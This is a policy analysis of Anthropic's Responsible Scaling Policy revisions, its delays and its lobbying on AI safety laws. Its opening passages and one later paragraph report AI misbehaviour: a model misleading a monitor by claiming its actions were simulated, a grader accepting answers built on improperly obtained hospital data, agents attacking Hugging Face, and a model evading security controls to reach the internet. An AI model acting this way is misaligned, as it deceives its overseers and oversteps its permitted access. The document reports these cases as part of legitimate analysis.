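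Someone who accepts MIRI's premises could therefore grant that Claude behaves better than OpenAI's models and still expect both companies to fail. For someone less certain, a difference between today's models matters if it comes from methods that keep working as models become more capable. The alignment practice that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5 may be one such method, but nobody has tested it on a model far more capable than its developers.

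Today's behaviour could also affect future models more directly, because companies increasingly use current models to grade, monitor and help build the next ones. A model that cheats at this work could pass its faults on. OpenAI's automated grader marked as correct some of the answers based on the improperly obtained hospital data. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

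## Safety promises under competition

Anthropic's tests showed little difference between two versions of Mythos 5, and it chose the more convenient one. A promise that could cost a company months of sales while its rivals carry on is a harder test of whether its safety lead will last. Anthropic made such a promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The promise to pause

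The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its designers' intentions. Anthropic would test its models for specific dangerous capabilities. A model that had one would need a matching set of safeguards, which the company called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic also committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures, according to the original wording reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

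Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four thresholds.

| If a model could... | Anthropic would need... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse, and ASL-3 security against thieves without state backing |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define |
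| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, which could stop thieves working for a state, and probably another written case |

Anthropic also promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it.

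According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had been promising to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. This standard was loose, because Anthropic put no number on "acceptable". *Responsible Scaling*, an early review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended an absolute limit on risk, with a government or industry body eventually setting it.

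### An exception that grew

The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, not merely a careless competitor, was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it.

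The second version, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards even if another developer was only about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, Anthropic said it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, but as Williams and Freund point out, it made every safeguard in the policy conditional in principle.

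Anthropic loosened the policy in smaller ways too. In May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is sensible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

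### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off. It wrote the least-bad defence into the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

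| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lag behind capabilities | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at the highest research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Written case that automated AI research is safe enough | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
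| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering overall risk |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A Roadmap of public goals that aren't binding |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up promises about models it hadn't built yet, and those are the models MIRI worries about. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Previously, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

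The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic must match them. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, neither rule applies. The lead has changed so often in recent years that this may well be the usual case.

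Even the rule for a clear lead would be expensive to follow. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, describes Anthropic with a two-month lead and evidence that it can't control its newest model. The delay costs it perhaps $2 billion of market value a day, or about $120 billion if it lasted two months. Under that pressure, Anthropic probably tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training.

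Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, restores a little of what the rewrite removed. The company now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

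The July version also redefines when AI research counts as automated. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. METR's results on task length suggest the second condition may be met soon, but Anthropic uses a broader measure of capability.

If AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much, the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic says this wouldn't cross the threshold, because it gives no reason to expect runaway growth. The threshold is a fair way to watch for recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't measure acceleration. A company could bring dangerous AI forward by years and stay under the threshold as long as the trend looked steady.

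### When every company adds only a little

The new policy has a procedure for going ahead when the danger is high. Anthropic may rely partly on what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

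These are real constraints. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. But it can admit that the risk is too high and still proceed. The relative standard, once an exception in a footnote, is now an ordinary route to approval, and nobody outside Anthropic's structure has a veto.

Marginal reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose three companies sell models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and that this raises the chance of an attack by 5 percentage points. The terrorist needs only one model, so if any one company withdrew, he would use another company's. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk, even though together they add all 5 points.

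Risk can also climb in steps. Suppose the industry's total risk starts at 3 per cent, and each of three companies is willing to add 1 percentage point to whatever its rivals already impose. The first company raises the total to 4 per cent. The second treats that as the background and raises it to 5, and the third raises it to 6. The risk has doubled, although no company has added more than 1 point.

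Much depends on whom the word "unavoidably" applies to. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can avoid the risk from the other's models, but a government with power over both companies could avoid either risk. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

The same reasoning should excuse less when the danger is losing control of a model. A terrorist can substitute one company's chatbot for another's, but each company that builds a superintelligence adds a separate risk that it will be misaligned. In the earlier example of three companies with independent risks, even the safest added 6 points to the total risk, which a conscientious board should find very hard to approve.

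### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at length. He joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, and he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't back out of, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

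Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out safeguards, agree on when they were needed, and give governments something to turn into law. He never expected voluntary pauses to provide most of the benefit, and before joining Anthropic he had recommended escape clauses for companies whose rivals wouldn't cooperate. Political support for slowing AI then fell well short of his hopes, so he now puts more weight on companies disclosing their risks.

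He also thinks the old rules gave Anthropic bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Some of the future requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Meeting ASL-3 took a lot of effort, and Karnofsky says nobody can currently reach the highest level on the research organisation RAND's security scale.

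Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company had presented it as a promise. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Such protection is now only a recommendation.

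Habryka also cites a written exchange, in which someone complained online that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had been explaining where the lines were, not saying that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answers that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

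Karnofsky has asked for more specific evidence of who promised what and who relied on it. The request is reasonable, and few people have given any. But Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, remembers Anthropic staff justifying their work in 2022 by saying that the company wouldn't push the frontier, and later by pointing to the policy. Yudkowsky says he never believed in the policy and so doesn't feel betrayed.

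The right to revise the policy is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic violated its text, but a weaker one against the charge that the company misled people, because staff used the policy to answer critics and Anthropic gained trust from it. The old escape clause doesn't cover the change, because it applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation the company feared hadn't arisen. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to reach some thresholds first.

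Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

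They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a frank report and carries on. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and assesses its own performance.

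Anthropic has met at least one of those goals early. It planned to build a system by January 2027 that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. So a non-binding goal can still lead to useful work. But this goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model, so meeting it is only weak evidence of what the company would do if safety meant falling behind a rival.

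### The delay in November

Better evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to release rather than training. It also quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its tools for catching misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

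Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Nolan reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it.

This counts against the view that dropping the promise meant Anthropic would never slow down. It also fits Mowshowitz's remark in April that he had more hope in companies taking a stand now than in their promises to take one later. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and sacrifices something important to do so.

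Six weeks probably doesn't meet that test. At the earlier illustrative rate of half a percentage point of risk per month, a six-week delay would reduce risk by about 0.75 points, and only if no rival filled the gap. The cost is unclear. Amodei called such delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. If investors were welcoming the caution rather than reacting to something else, that slightly weakens the company's argument that it can't afford to pause alone, at least for short pauses.

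Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks it must give up when its rivals aren't bound by the same rule.

### What rivals copied

The policy is the best available test of the race to the top, because Anthropic published it partly so that others would copy it. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and they write that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Although Mowshowitz complains about broken promises, he accepts that Anthropic got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

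Anthropic didn't invent the idea, however. The first edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* credits a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing, and mentions policies that governments were starting to propose. By 2025 Anthropic was describing its policy as partly a way to meet commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023 and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. With METR promoting the idea and governments asking for something like it, other companies would probably have published frameworks eventually.

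Anthropic was the first frontier company to adopt a safety framework and showed that a company could operate under one, which may have led rivals to adopt theirs months or even a few years earlier. Its defenders should be careful about claiming much more. When critics accuse Anthropic of speeding up AI, they reply that rivals would have built frontier models without it. If that is true, rivals might also have written safety frameworks without it.

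According to Axios, the Safety Index reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The companies kept publishing safety frameworks, but weakened the commitments that would have been most expensive to keep.

Anthropic can't take all the blame for this. OpenAI gave itself a similar exception for careless rivals in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, so version 3.0 can't have caused that change. But Anthropic had widened its own escape clause six months before OpenAI's change, which may have made the idea more respectable. All four companies face the same competition, which gives each of them a reason to weaken its promises without copying anyone. Still, if Anthropic's example can lead rivals to strengthen their promises, it can probably make weakening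 them easier too. Williams and Freund worried in March that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to promise less without disclosing more.

If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will make the same promise. The rule could help with cheap improvements, but it doesn't cover expensive safeguards such as a pause.

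Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the race to the top itself. He argues that Anthropic's lead pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, safety standards would still be too low even if every company copied the best practices.

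Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore stay slightly behind its rivals, keep some of its influence over their safety practices, and put less pressure on them to hurry. Several people remember Anthropic describing a similar policy in 2022.

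## Lobbying and calls for regulation as an offset

A law would bind every frontier developer, including those that don't want to copy Anthropic. Influence over legislation may therefore be the company's best chance of making up for speeding up AI. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic has argued for years that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to push for adequate rules.

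### What an offset requires

To offset some of the harm, lobbying has to help pass a law that reduces the risk and wouldn't have passed without a frontier company's support. Defeating a harmful law that would otherwise have passed also counts.

People tend to overlook the last condition. Academics, nonprofits and wealthy donors also lobby for AI safety without training frontier models. If their support would have been enough, Anthropic's position at the frontier added nothing to the lobbying.

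As in the break-even calculation, a company's credit for supporting a law is the risk the law would remove, multiplied by how much the company raised the law's chance of passing. A company that weakens a bill that would have passed anyway adds to the risk.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Early versions would also have let the state's attorney general seek penalties from a careless developer before anyone was harmed.

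In July 2024, Anthropic told state senator Scott Wiener that it would support his California AI safety bill, SB 1047, only if he changed it. Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that happened, rather than enforce detailed rules in advance, and to drop a planned new regulator. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

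The bill fails the first step of the test because it never became law. Anthropic's changes may have made it easier to pass, but they also weakened it. A more supportive letter from Amodei might have helped a little, but it wouldn't have answered Newsom's stated objection.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei attributes his mixed feelings about SB 1047 to the difficulty of writing rules for dangers that haven't appeared yet. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that matter very little can take 95 per cent of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. This is a fair argument for flexible rules. But in the same essay he asks for the government to have the power to block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. About two years earlier, Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove much of SB 1047's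 power to enforce safety before harm occurred.

### The federal ban and California's second attempt

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating a federal AI law in their place. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times as too blunt and proposed a national standard that would make developers disclose their safety practices. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked the White House in March to protect AI companies from the growing number of state laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

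The margin suggests that Anthropic's help wasn't necessary, and state attorneys general, several Republican governors and child-safety groups had also objected. But the outcome was less certain than the vote implies, because only days earlier two leading Republican senators had agreed on a five-year version of the ban, a deal that then collapsed. Amodei's article made it harder for supporters of the ban to say that the whole industry needed it. Anthropic probably deserves some credit, and its position at the frontier helped, because criticism from inside the industry is more surprising.

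The defeat of the ban left California free to try again. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was mostly about disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by following federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

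SB 53 is the state law that best supports the offset argument. Anthropic was the only leading developer to support it before it passed. The governor, who had vetoed the previous bill, may have found it easier to sign one that a frontier company said it could accept.

But the legislature had passed the tougher SB 1047 without a clear endorsement from Anthropic, and Newsom's expert panel had recommended transparency laws, so SB 53 might well have passed anyway. Its effect on the risk of extinction is also probably small. The leading companies already published most of what it requires, and a developer can comply while building something it doesn't know how to control. The law mainly makes it harder for companies to stop disclosing this information, which has some value because companies have been weakening their voluntary promises.

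### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who spoke for the company on policy, said the bill had improved but still had serious problems. He thought some definitions were too broad, companies might not get a chance to fix a faulty safety plan before the state punished them, and 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting a safety incident. He also warned that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. He said a single national rule would be ideal.

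The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that parts of this were misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, so it couldn't burden a start-up. Courts normally keep the largest fines for the worst violations. Financial companies in New York already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks, and the first report under RAISE could be short. Bores thought giving companies a right to correct violations first would leave the law with almost no force.

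Bores had the stronger argument about small companies, since a company that can spend $100 million on a training run isn't small in any ordinary sense. Clark's complaint about vague definitions was more reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes to it. The changes brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped pass, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

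This is hard to reconcile with what Clark said while the bill awaited Hochul's decision. Anthropic may have helped later, or in private, but the legislature had already passed a stronger bill while the company was criticising it. If objections like Clark's contributed to the lower fines, Anthropic helped weaken the law. On the public evidence, the episode doesn't count as an offset and may count slightly against one. Amodei gives no details about Anthropic's part in the Illinois law, so it is hard to credit the company with much there either.

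### Political spending

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The main opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million by then. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It made Bores one of its first targets when he ran for Congress.

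Direct lobbying involves smaller sums. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is large by political standards but small for the company, which takes in that much in a little over two hours at its October 2026 run rate. The gift is unusual because a company was paying to elect people who would regulate it. In June, Amodei promised substantial financial backing for new proposals on testing AI models and on job losses.

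Campaign money reduces the risk only if it helps to elect legislators who then pass a useful law, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's $20 million donation did this. Rich individuals who worry about AI could also have given that much without building any. Anthropic's better claim is that its revenue could pay for far more in future, but it has to keep selling ever more capable models to earn that revenue.

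### From disclosure to binding rules

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked governments to make developers publish information. Amodei wrote in his June essay that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

Amodei's plan would require qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing-power threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei added that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons more than they resemble aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules. He welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as a small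 step in the same direction.

In September Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei pointed out that some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

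In his November essay, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for a law and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Measure | What Anthropic does by itself | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Has begun working with them | The same at every frontier company |
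| Risk assessments | Publishes regular reports under its own policy | One each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days, with safety and security work exempt | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Holding models back | A training delay of at least six weeks, and a pause in general releases | Government power to block both releases and internal training |

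Anthropic can stop any of the steps in the middle column whenever it likes, though they still have some value. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait could become longer over time. But these steps are voluntary, like the safety promises that competition has already weakened. They would support the argument about influence on law only if they made a law more likely, perhaps by showing legislators that a company can follow such rules and survive.

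### The leaked bill

Essays are a poor guide to what a company asks for in private, but the public could compare the two in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it set out proposals the company had been advocating since June.

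The draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, a deadline that Clark had thought too short for companies in New York.

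Congress already had a stronger bill to consider, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it relies on outside evaluators, but it includes standards and licences for them. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicting that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

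The rules for the court also favoured the developer. Hashim reports that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending one over a catastrophic risk.

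The draft would also have overridden much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three state laws that Amodei had listed as achievements in June. Congress can reasonably replace state laws with a better national one, but this draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have tightened it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least be able to evolve.

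Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended parts of the draft. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted courts to guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power. He said the thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, and said some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to become legal text.

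Anthropic had a good reason to worry about abuse, because the Commerce Department had forced it to restrict its best models that June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the worry seriously but thinks Cimino was wrong to compare the procedure to emergency orders over workplace hazards and chemicals, where a mistake does limited damage. A mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

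Hashim says the draft has good rules on company security and handles escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also found the draft stronger in some ways, but didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have removed so much state law.

Anthropic's published positions before and after the leak were both stronger than the draft.

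| | June essay | Draft published in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Registered evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can stop a model | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
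| State safety laws | Not discussed | Overrides many of them | States free to go further in most areas |

Anthropic's draft bill doesn't count as an offset. It isn't law, and it could have raised the risk if it had displaced the FRONTIER Act. In this case, Anthropic's position at the frontier made its influence more dangerous, because a legislator who wants to look serious about safety might well trust a bill from the company with the best safety reputation.

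The November essay proposes fixes for the main faults. In it, Amodei also wrote that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, which Mowshowitz noted with approval. But the draft that followed the June essay was flawed on licensing even though the essay itself was sound, so the next draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than another essay.

### Whether a frontier company's support helps

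The strongest evidence that Anthropic can move other companies came on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's essay. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Sam Altman promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

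An outsider probably couldn't have got this response. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Musk signed its letter but Altman and Hassabis didn't. But the companies had other reasons to listen in 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for help with slowing down. Amodei may mostly have given his rivals a convenient moment to say what they were already prepared to say.

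Agreement among companies hasn't yet produced a law. Grech writes that President Trump, who had already said that slowing down would help China, called the September essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after it was published. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

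The companies asked again on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said companies should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The position is striking for Brockman, who helped to fund Leading the Future. Supporting regulation in an essay takes a company very little effort compared with opposing a bill, so what rivals' lobbyists do when Congress debates one will be a better test of their sincerity.

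A company's support can also hurt a bill. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a growing political liability. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. The details don't support this argument very well. Parekh notes that Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of those businesses would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that safety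 advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Even a weak charge of regulatory capture can damage a bill, though, and the charge is easier to make against a frontier company than against a professor or a charity. Critics who want stricter rules make a similar charge. In September, Karpf granted that Amodei was sincere, and perhaps the least bad of the AI chief executives, but argued that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. In his view, industry leaders shouldn't set the pace or design their own regulator.

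Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and Karpf replied that supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may be badly paid compared with the engineers they sit beside, and may hope the company will hire them. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

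This objection is good against the voluntary version but weaker against Amodei's whole position, because in September he asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he included them in his outline for a law. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that forced its rivals to do what it already does, but that doesn't make the rule bad.

### How much time the proposals would buy

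Even if Congress adopted Amodei's ideas, they might not make up for much lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the main proposals would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

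| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

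At the earlier illustrative rate of half a percentage point of risk per month, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would remove 1.75 to 2.5 points. The delay would more than offset the three months by which Anthropic may have sped up AI if it caused a third of the recent speed-up, but at most about a fifth of a total effect of two years.

In these figures, Anthropic gets all the credit for the law. If its support made the law 20 percentage points more likely to pass, its share of the delay would average between three weeks and a month, too little to offset even the three months. Other parts of the framework, such as testing and the power to block models, could reduce the risk without delaying anything, so the delay isn't the whole benefit. But an offset as large as Anthropic might need would probably require a much stronger law, or much more influence over whether it passes.

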